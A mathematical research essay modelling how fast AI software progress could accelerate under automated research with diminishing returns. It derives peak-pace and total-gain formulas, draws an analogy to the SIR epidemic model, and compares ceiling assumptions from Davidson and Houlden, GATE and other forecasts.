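### When the pace peaks, and how high

The pace peaks when r reaches 1. Since r equals r0(1 − u), this happens when u is 1 − 1/r0, or after

s* = N(1 − 1/r0) = (r0 − 1)/k

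doublings. With an r0 of 2, the peak comes halfway to the ceiling. With an r0 of 1.2, it comes a sixth of the way there, and with 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, 72% of the way. The value of p makes no difference to where the peak comes.

Acceleration is therefore hard to sustain over many doublings. In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson equates ten years of AI progress with about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or 33 doublings, and thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 along the way. According to the formula, for r to stay above 1 throughout, r0 would have to be at least 5.9 if the ceiling is 40 doublings away, while 2.1 is enough if it is 64 doublings away.

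To find the height of the peak, substitute u = 1 − 1/r0 into the expression for the pace. The logarithm becomes −ln r0, which gives

log2(v_peak/v0) = pN × [1 − (1 + ln r0)/r0].

Replacing N with r0/k turns this into

v_peak = v0 × 2^((p/k)(r0 − 1 − ln r0)).

If r0 is 2, p is 0.3 and N is 40, then k is 0.05 and p/k is 6. The second bracket is 2 − 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, so the pace doubles 1.84 times and peaks at 3.6 times its starting value.

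When r0 is only slightly above 1, the pace barely rises. With the same p and N, it rises by at most 4% for an r0 of 1.1, 13% for 1.2 and 46% for 1.4. When r0 is close to 1, the number of times the pace doubles is roughly proportional to the square of r0 − 1, because a higher r0 makes the acceleration both stronger and longer. The four-line algorithm gives slightly higher peaks than the formula (2% higher for an r0 of 1.2 and 8% higher for 3.6) because it applies each value of r to a whole doubling before lowering it.

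### Two measures of the total gain

The total gain is harder to define than the peak speed, because given unlimited time every path would gain N doublings, however slow the last ones were. A useful measure has to stop counting at some point, and the pace gives two natural places to stop.

The first is when the pace is back at v0, its value at the start of the loop. By then the acceleration has come and gone. Setting log2(v/v0) to zero gives

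1 − u = e^(−r0 u).

One solution is u = 0, the starting point. If r0 is above 1, there is a second solution, which has to be found numerically. It is about 0.31 when r0 is 1.2, 0.80 when r0 is 2, and 0.97 when r0 is 3.6. The equation doesn't contain p or f. A higher p makes the pace climb further and then fall further, but the pace returns to its starting value at the same software level.

The second place to stop is when the pace has fallen back to what it was before automation, v0/f. From then on, fully automated research improves software no faster than people once did. The corresponding equation is

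u + ln(1 − u)/r0 = −log2(f)/(pN).

This measure includes the benefit of the initial speed-up. It also works if r0 is below 1, in which case the pace falls from the start.

The first equation also appears in the standard model of an epidemic, called SIR, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. It falls in proportion to the share of the population still susceptible, just as r in the software model falls in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* gives the equation 1 − ρ = e^(−R0 ρ), where ρ is the share of the population that an epidemic eventually infects and R0 is the reproduction number at the start. If r0 replaces R0, ρ becomes the share of the distance to the ceiling that software covers before the pace returns to v0.

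The match extends to the peak. The largest share of people infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which is also the bracket in the first formula for the peak pace. *Epidemic interventions* shows how to find both the peak and the final size of an outbreak without working out its course over time, by using a quantity that stays constant throughout. The same shortcut works for software because the pace depends only on how far software has come. (The timing of the two processes is different, so an epidemic curve plotted against the calendar would not look like software progress.)

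*Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* proves that an outbreak can infect at most 29.8% of the population after its peak, with the maximum at an R0 of about 2.15. This theorem carries over directly to software progress. After the pace of progress peaks, software can cover at most about 30% of the total distance to the ceiling before the pace returns to its starting value. If the ceiling is 40 doublings away, the limit is about 12 doublings.

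### A worked example

The table uses the starting values from the earlier examples, with a p of 0.3, a ceiling 40 doublings away and an initial speed-up of 8, so the initial pace is one doubling every 0.375 months. The formulas give the number of doublings, and numerically integrating ds/v along each path gives the times.

| r0 | Peak after | Peak pace relative to v0 | Back at starting pace after | Back at pre-automation pace after |
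|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls from the start | 1 | – | 16 doublings, 16.5 months |
| 1.2 | 6.7 doublings, 2.3 months | 1.13 | 12.5 doublings, 4.3 months | 27 doublings, 18 months |
| 2 | 20 doublings, 3.6 months | 3.6 | 32 doublings, 5.6 months | 36 doublings, 10 months |
| 3.6 | 29 doublings, 2.7 months | 21 | 39 doublings, 3.2 months | 39.5 doublings, 4.0 months |

At the pace before automation, one doubling every three months, 36 doublings would take nine years. With an r0 of 2, they take ten months. Most of this difference comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, since at that pace, held constant, 36 doublings would take 13.5 months. With an r0 of 1.2, the 27 doublings take 18 months, compared with 10 months at the same constant pace, because the long slowdown after the peak adds far more time than the slight acceleration saves.

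The time the pace takes to return to its starting value, v0, first rises with r0 and then falls. When r0 is close to 1, the pace returns to v0 after only a few doublings. When r0 is very high, software gets nearly all the way to the efficiency ceiling, but so fast that it takes little time. In this example, the time is longest, a little over six months, when r0 is about 1.5. A short burst could therefore mean that returns are either weak or very strong.

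With an r0 of 3.6, progress peaks at about 170 times its pace before automation, when software doubles every 13 hours. The standard model allows such speeds because it puts a ceiling on the level of software but not on the speed of progress.

Davidson and Houlden report their results as progress within a fixed period, such as a year, which also avoids counting the slow final doublings. After one year, software in the example has doubled about 15 times if r0 is 0.8, 24 times if it is 1.2, 36.5 times if it is 2 and 40 times if it is 3.6. The last two figures are close because both paths are near the ceiling by then, so the higher returns mainly get software there sooner.

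The rows span a plausible range. Tadepalli estimates that the returns to efficiency improvements are 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This is only a rough guide to r0, because Tadepalli's model does not count compute for experiments. If r0 is 1.07 and the other inputs are unchanged, progress peaks at 2% above its starting pace, after fewer than three doublings. At the upper end of the interval the peak is about seven times the starting pace, and at the lower end progress never accelerates.

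Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurts" when discussing acceleration that ends because the elasticities change, and argue that even temporary acceleration would be notable. The table supports this for an r0 of 2, where the acceleration ends after 20 doublings but makes software a million times better. For an r0 of 1.2, the initial speed-up matters much more than the acceleration.

### Large gains without acceleration

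Feedback can contribute to the gain even when r0 is below 1. With an r0 of 0.8, software doubles 16 times before the pace of progress returns to its pre-automation value, and by then the software is almost 90,000 times better.

Some of that gain would have happened without feedback. If the AI workforce stayed at its initial size as software improved, the factor 2^(ps) would drop out of the formula for the pace, leaving only exhaustion. The pace would then fall to its pre-automation value after about 7 doublings instead of 16. Feedback that is too weak to speed up progress can therefore still more than double the total gain by making the pace fall more slowly.

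Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar effect in a separate model. In this model, better AI raises research productivity exponentially, but productivity also falls as AI approaches a frontier, in proportion to a fixed power of the remaining distance. Burtsev calls the ratio of the two effects' strengths the recursive reproduction number. If the feedback has constant strength and acts without delay, this ratio falls linearly to zero at the frontier, exactly as r does under Davidson and Houlden's rule.

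Burtsev's numerical scenarios add a half-year delay before an improvement benefits research, and only half of the potential feedback takes effect at first. Without any feedback, AI takes 24 years to get halfway to the frontier and 96 years to get 80% of the way. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number always below 1, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback Burtsev considers shortens them to 4.5 and just under 5 years.

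Even the weak feedback saves 22 years in reaching the further milestone, compared with less than three for the nearer one. The saving grows with distance because AI researchers that are slightly better at every stage speed up progress where it would otherwise be slowest. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and the dates are not forecasts.

### Changing one input at a time

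The next table starts from the case with an r0 of 2 and changes one other input at a time, to the lowest and highest values in Davidson and Houlden's ranges. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 years of progress away and convert each year into four doublings, so N ranges from 24 to 64. The table gives the peak pace relative to the pace before automation, to make different initial speed-ups comparable.

| Change | Peak pace relative to pre-automation | Doublings until back at starting pace | Months until back at starting pace | Doublings until back at pre-automation pace |
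|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 32 | 5.6 | 36 |
| f = 2 | 7 | 32 | 22 | 34 |
| f = 32 | 115 | 32 | 1.4 | 37 |
| p = 0.15 | 15 | 32 | 8.0 | 38 |
| p = 0.6 | 103 | 32 | 3.0 | 34 |
| N = 24 | 17 | 19 | 4.4 | 22 |
| N = 64 | 62 | 51 | 6.1 | 56 |

The initial speed-up, f, changes only how fast software improves. If f doubles, software reaches every level in half the time and the peak pace doubles, as Davidson and Houlden also find in their simulations. The path of r against software doublings stays the same, because r depends on how far software has improved and not on how quickly. Burtsev likewise finds that higher baseline research productivity can speed up progress without making the feedback self-amplifying.

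A higher f raises the total gain by the second measure, because the pace has further to fall before it returns to its old value. The effect is small when r0 is 2, because the pace drops steeply near the ceiling. It is larger when r0 is 1.2, where raising f from 2 to 32 increases the gain from 20 to 30 doublings.

Davidson suggests approximating the effect of extra computing hardware by raising f, because he thinks doubling the initial speed has a similar effect to doubling compute. Progress would then be faster throughout, but the total improvement in software would not be much larger, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

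The labour elasticity, p, affects how far the pace moves in either direction. Doubling p doubles the exponent in the formula for the peak, which squares the ratio of the peak pace to v0. With an r0 of 2, that ratio is 1.9 if p is 0.15, 3.6 if p is 0.3 and 12.8 if p is 0.6. A higher p also makes the decline steeper, and the pace returns to its pre-automation value slightly earlier, after 34 doublings instead of 36.

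The peak pace depends on p and N only through their product, so doubling p raises it as much as doubling N, the distance to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's range for p is proportionally wider than their range for N, so uncertainty about p affects the peak more than uncertainty about N does. They describe p as less important than their other inputs, which is true of the total gain but not of the peak pace.

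The distance to the ceiling has the largest effect on the total gain. By the first measure, the gain is exactly proportional to N, so a ceiling twice as far away allows twice as many doublings. The duration changes much less. Raising N from 24 to 64 doublings adds 32 doublings to the gain but less than two months to the duration, because the peak speed also rises.

The distance to the ceiling, N, hardly matters at the beginning. With an r0 of 2, the first ten doublings take 2.5 months if the ceiling is 24 doublings away and 2.4 months if it is 64 away. In Davidson's simulations, a more distant ceiling likewise makes extreme outcomes more likely without changing the chance of moderate ones much. Replying to a reader who thought the ceiling might be much higher, he raised the most optimistic estimate of how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of human learning from 10 orders of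 magnitude to 16 and reran the simulations. The chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15%. The chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

Starting returns, r0, are the only input that strongly affects all three results. They determine whether the pace peaks and what share of the distance software covers before the pace returns to its starting value. Together with pN, they also determine how high the peak is, and their effect on it grows with pN. If p were 0.6 and N were 64, an r0 of 1.2 would raise the pace by less than half, but an r0 of 3.6 would raise it about 17,000-fold, at which point the model no longer plausibly describes any research process.

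### If returns run out before the physical limit

In the standard model, the starting returns (r0), their rate of decline (k) and the distance to the ceiling (N) are related by k = r0/N, so any two of them determine the third.

The effect of higher starting returns on the peak pace depends on whether the ceiling or k stays fixed. In the worked example, raising r0 from 2 to 3.6 with the ceiling fixed at 40 doublings also raises k from 0.05 to 0.09, so r starts higher but falls faster. The peak pace rises from 3.6 to 21 times v0. If k stays at 0.05 instead, the ceiling moves to 72 doublings away, and the pace peaks after 52 doublings at about 240 times v0, more than ten times the peak with the ceiling fixed.

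There is no strong reason to expect returns to last until the physical limit. Ord lists several possible ceilings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what other algorithms could do with the same computation. Training data might lack information that some skills require. Progress might stall even earlier because of limitations in the AI systems that started the process, in which case different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

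The formulas use the point at which r reaches zero, r0/k, regardless of where the physical limit is. Suppose the physical limit is 40 doublings away and r0 is 2, but r falls by 0.1 per doubling instead of 0.05. Returns then reach zero after 20 doublings. The pace peaks at 1.9 times v0 after 10 doublings and falls back to v0 after 16, about four months from the start. Software could in principle still improve by a factor of a million or more, but further research along the same lines would not produce that improvement.

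If r declines slowly enough, the physical limit determines the total gain, and k determines only how fast software reaches that limit. With a k of 0.025, for example, r would still be 1 when software reached the limit after 40 doublings. Progress would keep speeding up to 12.8 times the starting pace by that point, then stop suddenly. Reaching the limit would take about four months.

A new research approach could also restart the loop after it has slowed. Burtsev interprets the frontier as the limit of one research paradigm, and a new architecture or training method could push that limit outwards. Each extra doubling of room raises r by k. If k is 0.1 and r has fallen to 0.4, a breakthrough that adds 10 doublings of room lifts r to 1.4, and progress speeds up again for another four doublings. Burtsev notes that AI development could go through several such episodes, each ending as researchers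 exhaust the opportunities from the latest breakthrough.

Treating k as an input in its own right is useful because the rate of decline is easier to observe, at least in principle, than the distance to the physical limit. That distance is very hard to estimate. One critic in the online discussion objected that known physical limits hardly constrain it, and Davidson agreed that the estimates are especially speculative. If researchers measured r at two software levels several doublings apart, they could calculate k from the difference, and the formulas for the peak would need no estimate of N. But the calculation would still assume that r keeps falling at the same rate.

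## When is growth hyperbolic, fast exponential or a brief burst?

This section sorts growth paths into three types by how the pace changes as software improves, although the peak pace and the total gain vary smoothly with the inputs. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling of software speeds up the next by a similar percentage. In fast exponential growth, the pace jumps when AI takes over research and then stays roughly constant over many doublings. In a brief burst, the pace also jumps but soon falls.

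No path below a ceiling stays hyperbolic or exponential forever, so the criteria have to cover a limited number of doublings. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but it is convenient to call growth a brief burst if the pace falls to half its starting value within ten doublings, which is a thousandfold improvement in software. Otherwise, growth is hyperbolic for a while if the pace at least doubles before it peaks, and fast exponential if it does not. The formula for the pace then gives these boundaries.

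| p | N | Brief burst if r0 is below | Hyperbolic for a while if r0 is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.99 | 1.4 |

Hyperbolic growth requires r to start well above 1 and fall slowly. Davidson and Houlden's median r0 of 1.2 gives fast exponential growth in every row, as does an r0 of 2 if p is only 0.15. A higher p magnifies every change in pace, which narrows the exponential range at both ends.

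A nearby ceiling produces a burst even if returns start high. With an r0 of 2, a p of 0.3 and a ceiling only 5 doublings away, the pace peaks at 1.17 times its starting value and falls back to that starting value after four doublings. For the pace to double, r0 would have to be almost 10.

Individual parts of an AI system may have ceilings this low. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of their maximum possible efficiency, they can only become twice as efficient. Growth can also stall if AI improves just one of two necessary processes. If each takes half the computation, eliminating the computation for one only doubles overall efficiency.

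### A gradual boundary at r = 1

Returns slightly above 1 hardly accelerate anything. Suppose r0 is 1 + e, where e is small. At the start, each doubling of software doubles the pace about pe times. This effect shrinks to zero over roughly Ne doublings, so its average is about half its initial value. Multiplying pe/2 by Ne gives the total number of times the pace doubles, and the peak is therefore

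v_peak/v0 ≈ 2^(pN e²/2).

If p is 0.3 and N is 40, the approximation gives a rise of 1% for an r0 of 1.05 and 4% for an r0 of 1.1. At higher values of r0, it overestimates the rise. It gives 18% for an r0 of 1.2, compared with 13% from the exact formula, and 95% instead of 46% for an r0 of 1.4.

Paths just above and just below the boundary also have similar timelines. With the usual starting pace of one doubling every 0.375 months, the first ten doublings take about 3.9 months if r0 is 1.05 and 4.4 months if it is 0.95.

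It therefore matters whether a forecast assumes a ceiling. Tadepalli finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random. That model holds research returns (r) constant, so the growth rate eventually goes to infinity if r is even slightly above 1, but not if it is slightly below. With a ceiling, these cases would be almost indistinguishable, and the probability that r exceeds 1 would be a poor guide to the probability of a large acceleration.

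### One path through all three types

Growth on a single path can start out hyperbolic, become nearly exponential and then slow down. With an r0 of 2, a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 40 doublings away, the pace triples over the first 14 doublings, which take about three months. Over the next 11 doublings, which take about five weeks, the pace stays within 15% of its peak, so growth is close to exponential. The 11 doublings after that take almost six months, and by the end of them the pace is about a thirtieth of its peak.

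Ord describes a similar sequence with a different cause. Progress starts out exponential at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. But some steps, such as training a new model, may always take a certain minimum time. If each trip still improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles into a faster exponential, then levels off near a ceiling.

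In the standard model, by contrast, the period of exponential growth comes from r passing through 1. An observer could not tell this apart from the effect of a minimum generation time by looking at doubling times alone. If a minimum generation time is the cause, finding a way to train models faster could restart the acceleration. If r has fallen to 1, faster training would speed up progress once, but each further doubling would still take longer than the last.

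### The jump from automation

The initial speed-up, f, happens whatever the value of r, but people often confuse it with acceleration by feedback. On a graph of software doublings against time, the initial speed-up makes the line steeper at one point, while feedback makes it curve upwards afterwards.

The size of the initial speed-up can matter more for a long time than whether growth then accelerates or decelerates. Suppose one loop has an initial speed-up of 16 and an r0 of 0.8, so it decelerates, and another has an initial speed-up of 2 and an r0 of 2, so it accelerates. Both again have a p of 0.3 and an N of 40. After three months, software has doubled about ten times in the decelerating loop and twice in the accelerating one. After a year, it has doubled 18 times in the decelerating loop and 14 times in the accelerating one, which takes a little over 14 months to catch up.

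Ord likewise warns that AI could advance dangerously fast without any change in the shape of growth. If automation simply made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human rate. Society would find it about as hard to adapt whether or not economists classified the growth as explosive.

### What could an observer tell early on?

With a p of 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, 10% less if r is 2, and 5% more if r is 0.8. Measurement errors could easily hide such small differences.

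Suppose an observer's estimates of successive doubling times have independent random errors of about 20%, and r stays constant. If the trend must be at least two standard errors from zero, the observer would need about six doublings to distinguish an r of 2 from exponential growth, and twelve for an r of 1.2. With errors of 50%, the numbers rise to 11 and 22. But if r0 is 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, r drops below 1 after seven doublings, so the acceleration would end before the observer could detect it.

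Historical data do not determine the type of growth in advance. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, with a median of 1.4 and a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. If these were values of r0, with a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 40 doublings away, the low end would give a brief burst, the median fast exponential growth and the high end hyperbolic growth.

Sudden changes are easier to detect. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from many AI tests into a single capability score. They also created artificial data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, to see how soon a statistical method would detect the change. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months. However, the method also reported an acceleration in, on average, 38% of cases where none had occurred, so they recommend it only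 as a prompt for further investigation.

In real data, Ho and colleagues found that progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. They think this was probably due to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique can therefore produce the same kind of break as automation, without a feedback loop. Acceleration by feedback would be more gradual. In the example with an r0 of 2, the pace takes about seven and a half doublings to double.

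Researchers can also disagree about the shape of growth in the same data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person, and it described the growth of these time horizons as exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data instead and concluded that growth had already passed its steepest point. They meant the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and did not offer it as a rigorous forecast.

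The apparent shape of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Even on an agreed scale, monthly gains of 10%, 20% and then 30% would not imply hyperbolic growth, since the monthly gain could keep rising by 10 percentage points indefinitely without the total reaching infinity in finite time.

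An observer could instead measure the strength of the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score based on the method of Ho and colleagues. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

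An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase, however. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their method still needs repeated measurements, but observers do not have to wait for the acceleration itself.

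### What counts as an explosion?

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raises the question of how big, how long and how fast an intelligence explosion has to be to count as one. Recent definitions differ, with some based on the shape of growth and others on its size.

The strictest definitions of an explosion require growth to infinity in finite time (Cunningham and colleagues) or acceleration without limit (Tadepalli). The two are equivalent in Tadepalli's model, and a ceiling rules out both. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) define an explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms while other inputs stay fixed. They add that AI itself would become explosively more intelligent only if intelligence kept rising without limit as effective training compute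 increased.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much weaker condition. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI being able to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, hardware or other outside inputs. An r0 of 1.05 would meet this definition at the start of the loop, even though the pace would rise by only 1%.

Greenblatt also requires a software-only singularity to continue until effective compute is more than 500 times above trend, which he equates to roughly five years of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress as four doublings of S, so five years correspond to 20 doublings above trend. The table applies this size threshold and the other definitions to three paths with p = 0.3, N = 40 and an initial speed-up of 8. It counts gains above trend until the pace falls back to its pre-automation value.

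| Definition | r0 = 0.8 | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity in finite time | No | No | No |
| Acceleration without limit | No | No | No |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | No | Yes, for 7 doublings | Yes, for 20 doublings |
| Five years of progress above trend | No, 2.7 years | Yes, 5.2 years | Yes, 8.2 years |

The path with an r0 of 1.2 passes the size threshold even though its pace never rises more than 13% above the starting value. Whether a path passes depends on how one converts effective compute into research labour. If a 500-fold gain in effective compute meant only a 500-fold gain in S, or about nine doublings, even the path with an r0 of 0.8 would pass. It ends up 11 doublings above trend, although it never accelerates after the initial jump.

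## How much does the assumed shape of the decline matter?

The boundaries between bursts, exponential growth and hyperbolic growth all depend on the assumption that r declines linearly, which Davidson and Houlden admit could be badly wrong. To test how much this assumption matters, one can hold the starting returns, the labour elasticity and the ceiling fixed and change only how the ceiling slows progress.

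The comparison below uses five rules, with a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 40 doublings away. Forty doublings is about a trillionfold improvement, close to the 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought's rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives for software.

### Five ways to approach a ceiling

**A hard stop.** Returns stay constant until software reaches the ceiling, where progress suddenly ends. Until then the pace follows the formula for constant returns, v/v0 = 2^(xs), with x = p(1 − 1/r0). If r0 is above 1, the pace peaks at the ceiling itself:

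v_peak/v0 = 2^(xN).

With an r0 of 2, x is 0.15 and the peak is 2^6, or 64 times the starting pace.

**A logistic brake.** This rule multiplies the same pace by 1 − S/Smax, where Smax is the software level at the ceiling. Biologists use the same factor to describe a population whose growth slows as it approaches the largest size that its environment can support. The pace is

v/v0 = 2^(xs) × (1 − S/Smax).

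It peaks when S/Smax equals x/(1 + x), at a height of

v_peak/v0 = 2^(xN) × x^x / (1 + x)^(1+x).

With an r0 of 2, the peak comes when software has reached 13% of its maximum level, about three doublings before the ceiling.

**A log brake.** Here the multiplier is 1 − s/N, the share of the doublings that still remain:

v/v0 = 2^(xs) × (1 − s/N).

The first factor grows at a constant rate of x ln 2 per doubling, while the second shrinks at a rate of 1/(N − s). The two rates are equal 1/(x ln 2) doublings before the ceiling, which gives

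v_peak/v0 = 2^(xN) / (e × xN ln 2),

where e is about 2.718. If xN ln 2 is below 1, the brake is stronger than the feedback from the beginning and the pace never rises. With the inputs used here, this happens whenever r0 is below about 1.14, so an r0 slightly above 1 is not enough for acceleration.

**A late decline.** The fourth rule lowers r itself, but slowly at first:

r = r0 (1 − (s/N)²).

Halfway to the ceiling, r has lost only a quarter of its starting value. Each doubling still doubles the pace p(1 − 1/r) times, so integrating as before, with u for s/N, gives

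log2(v/v0) = pN × [u − artanh(u)/r0],

where artanh(u) is half the natural logarithm of (1 + u)/(1 − u). The pace peaks when r reaches 1, at u = √(1 − 1/r0).

**A linear decline.** The last rule is Davidson and Houlden's own, r = r0 (1 − s/N).

The table gives the peak pace relative to the starting pace under each rule.

| Rule | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2 | r0 = 3.6 | Doublings before the peak, r0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
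| Hard stop | 4 | 64 | 406 | 40 |
| Logistic brake | 3.3 | 41 | 230 | 37 |
| Late decline | 1.5 | 9.2 | 65 | 28 |
| Log brake | 1.06 | 5.7 | 25 | 30 |
| Linear decline | 1.13 | 3.6 | 21 | 20 |

With an r0 of 2, the highest peak among the five rules is 18 times the lowest. Most of that gap is between the hard stop and the logistic brake on one side and the other three rules on the other. Under those three, the ceiling slows progress long before software reaches it, and their peaks differ by a factor of about 2.6. Raising r0 from 1.2 to 2 changes the peak by a larger factor than that under any of the three.

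For an r0 of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, the choice among the three gradual rules matters fairly little, since the pace never rises by more than about half. For the pace to triple or quadruple from the same starting point, returns must hold up almost all the way to the ceiling.

### Why two similar brakes behave so differently

The logistic and log brakes look alike, and both fall to zero at the ceiling. But the logistic brake depends on the level of software, which is tiny compared with its maximum until the last few doublings. Ten doublings before the ceiling, software is at 1/1,024 of its maximum, so the logistic brake reduces the pace by only 0.1%. The reduction is 3% five doublings before the ceiling and 50% one doubling before.

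The log brake slows the pace in proportion to the share of doublings completed. The first of the 40 doublings to the ceiling reduces the pace by 2.5%, and after 30 doublings the reduction is 75%.

Someone who thinks of software progress as a series of percentage gains may find the log brake more natural, because under it each doubling uses up an equal part of the available room. Under the logistic brake, researchers would hardly notice the ceiling until software was within a factor of about 30 of it.

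Each brake multiplies the pace by a factor that depends only on how close software is to the ceiling. But under the linear rule, each fall in r makes the next doubling slower relative to the one before, and these slowdowns accumulate, though they make little difference at first. With an r0 of 2, the pace after ten doublings is 2.4 times v0 under the linear rule and 2.1 times v0 under the log brake. After 36 doublings, it is 0.12 times v0 under the linear rule and still 4.2 times v0 under the log brake.

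### Speed, duration and total gain

Peak pace exaggerates some of the differences, because a very high peak is brief. The next table shows how long software takes to complete 20 and 36 doublings, again starting at one doubling every 0.375 months. The times come from numerically summing how long each small gain takes.

| Rule | 20 doublings, r0 = 1.2 | 36 doublings, r0 = 1.2 | 20 doublings, r0 = 2 | 36 doublings, r0 = 2 |
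|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 5.4 months | 7.7 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |
| Logistic brake | 5.4 months | 7.7 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |
| Late decline | 5.8 months | 20 months | 3.2 months | 4.0 months |
| Log brake | 7.2 months | 16 months | 3.9 months | 5.1 months |
| Linear decline | 8.0 months | over a century | 3.6 months | 10 months |

A millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings, takes three to four months under every rule if r0 is 2, and five to eight months if r0 is 1.2. The assumed shape therefore has a modest effect on forecasts of the first several months, but a much larger effect on forecasts of later progress, especially if returns start only slightly above 1.

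The total gain depends on the shape too. With an r0 of 1.2, the pace falls back to its starting value after 12.5 doublings under the linear decline, 20 under the log brake and 26 under the late decline. Under the logistic brake, it falls back to that value less than half a doubling before the ceiling.

The rules also give different results near the ceiling. Under the log brake, software never quite reaches the ceiling, but the number of doublings left eventually halves at a steady rate, about every two and a half months with an r0 of 1.2. Under the linear decline, each halving takes about 60 times as long as the one before. The conclusion that most of the last few doublings take too long to matter therefore depends on Davidson and Houlden's linear rule and does not follow from the existence of a ceiling alone.

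### What counts as the starting value of r?

Part of the difference between the rules comes from the meaning of r0. In the formula for the log brake, r0 is p/β, which leaves out the brake. But the brake already slows progress during the first doubling, and an observer would see the combined effect. The observed returns, r_obs, satisfy

1/r_obs = 1/r0 + 1/(p(N − s) ln 2).

An r0 of 1.2 corresponds to a starting r_obs of only about 1.05, an r0 of 2 to 1.6, and an r0 of 3.6 to 2.5.

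If a log brake was already slowing progress during the period researchers used to estimate r, their estimates include its effect, and a model that adds the brake again counts it twice. Setting the observed starting returns to 1.2, 2 and 3.6 avoids this and gives peaks of 1.7, 12 and 58 times the starting pace. These are close to the results for the late decline and well above those for the linear decline.

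The two starting values are the same for the hard stop, the late decline and the linear decline. For the logistic brake, the difference between them is negligible if the ceiling is 40 doublings away. Only the log brake requires the correction, but an influential economic model uses that brake.

### Limits in other simulators

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulator of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses the log brake for both software and hardware efficiency. For software, the growth rate is the rate that would apply without limits, g_S, multiplied by a bounding function:

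(dS/dt)/S = g_S(t) × Λ_S(S(t)),

Λ_S(S(t)) = (log Smax − log S(t)) / (log Smax − log S(0)).

The numerator is the remaining distance to the ceiling, and the denominator is the distance at the start of the simulation. Their ratio is 1 − s/N if s and N are both counted from the start. The maximum is an input that users can change.

But the simulation starts before full automation. If software doubles ten times before full automation and has 40 doublings left afterwards, the bounding function has already fallen to 0.8 by the time full automation begins. From then on, it falls in the same proportion as a log brake with an N of 40. The earlier start therefore lowers the pace at full automation by a fifth, but doesn't change the ratio of the peak pace to the pace at full automation.

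The peaks in the first table are not predictions from *GATE*. Its unbounded growth rate depends on spending on software research, which the simulator sets along with other investments, whereas the loop in the standard model is driven by AI labour. *GATE* also measures software differently, as the number of effective computations per physical computation.

The same simulator also contains something very close to a logistic brake. Computers produce heat, which limits how much hardware can run on Earth, so *GATE* converts the physical stock of compute, Q, into usable compute, Q/(1 + Q/C_L). The upper limit on usable compute, C_L, is about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, which assumes the most efficient conventional chips theoretically possible, running on 1% of the solar energy that Earth receives. If Q grows at a constant rate, usable compute grows at that rate multiplied by 1 minus its share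 of C_L, exactly as under a logistic brake. The heat limit therefore hardly matters until the last few doublings, whereas the model's efficiency limit slows progress from the first day.

An earlier simulator, Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, also limits algorithmic progress. The user sets the largest possible improvement over 2023, and growth approaches zero as algorithms near this limit. The default range for the limit comes from an internal poll, so its value is largely a matter of judgement, as is the shape of the decline in other models.

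Some forecasts leave out a software ceiling, which makes little difference unless limits act early. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a law of motion for software with constant β. Growth stays below hyperbolic because AI automates an ever larger share of research but never all of it. Most of the model's simulations produce a thousandfold to ten-millionfold gain in AI efficiency by 2035, or about 10 to 23 doublings. With a ceiling 40 doublings away, adding a logistic brake would reduce the pace at the top of that range by less than a thousandth of one percent, while a log brake would reduce it by 58%.

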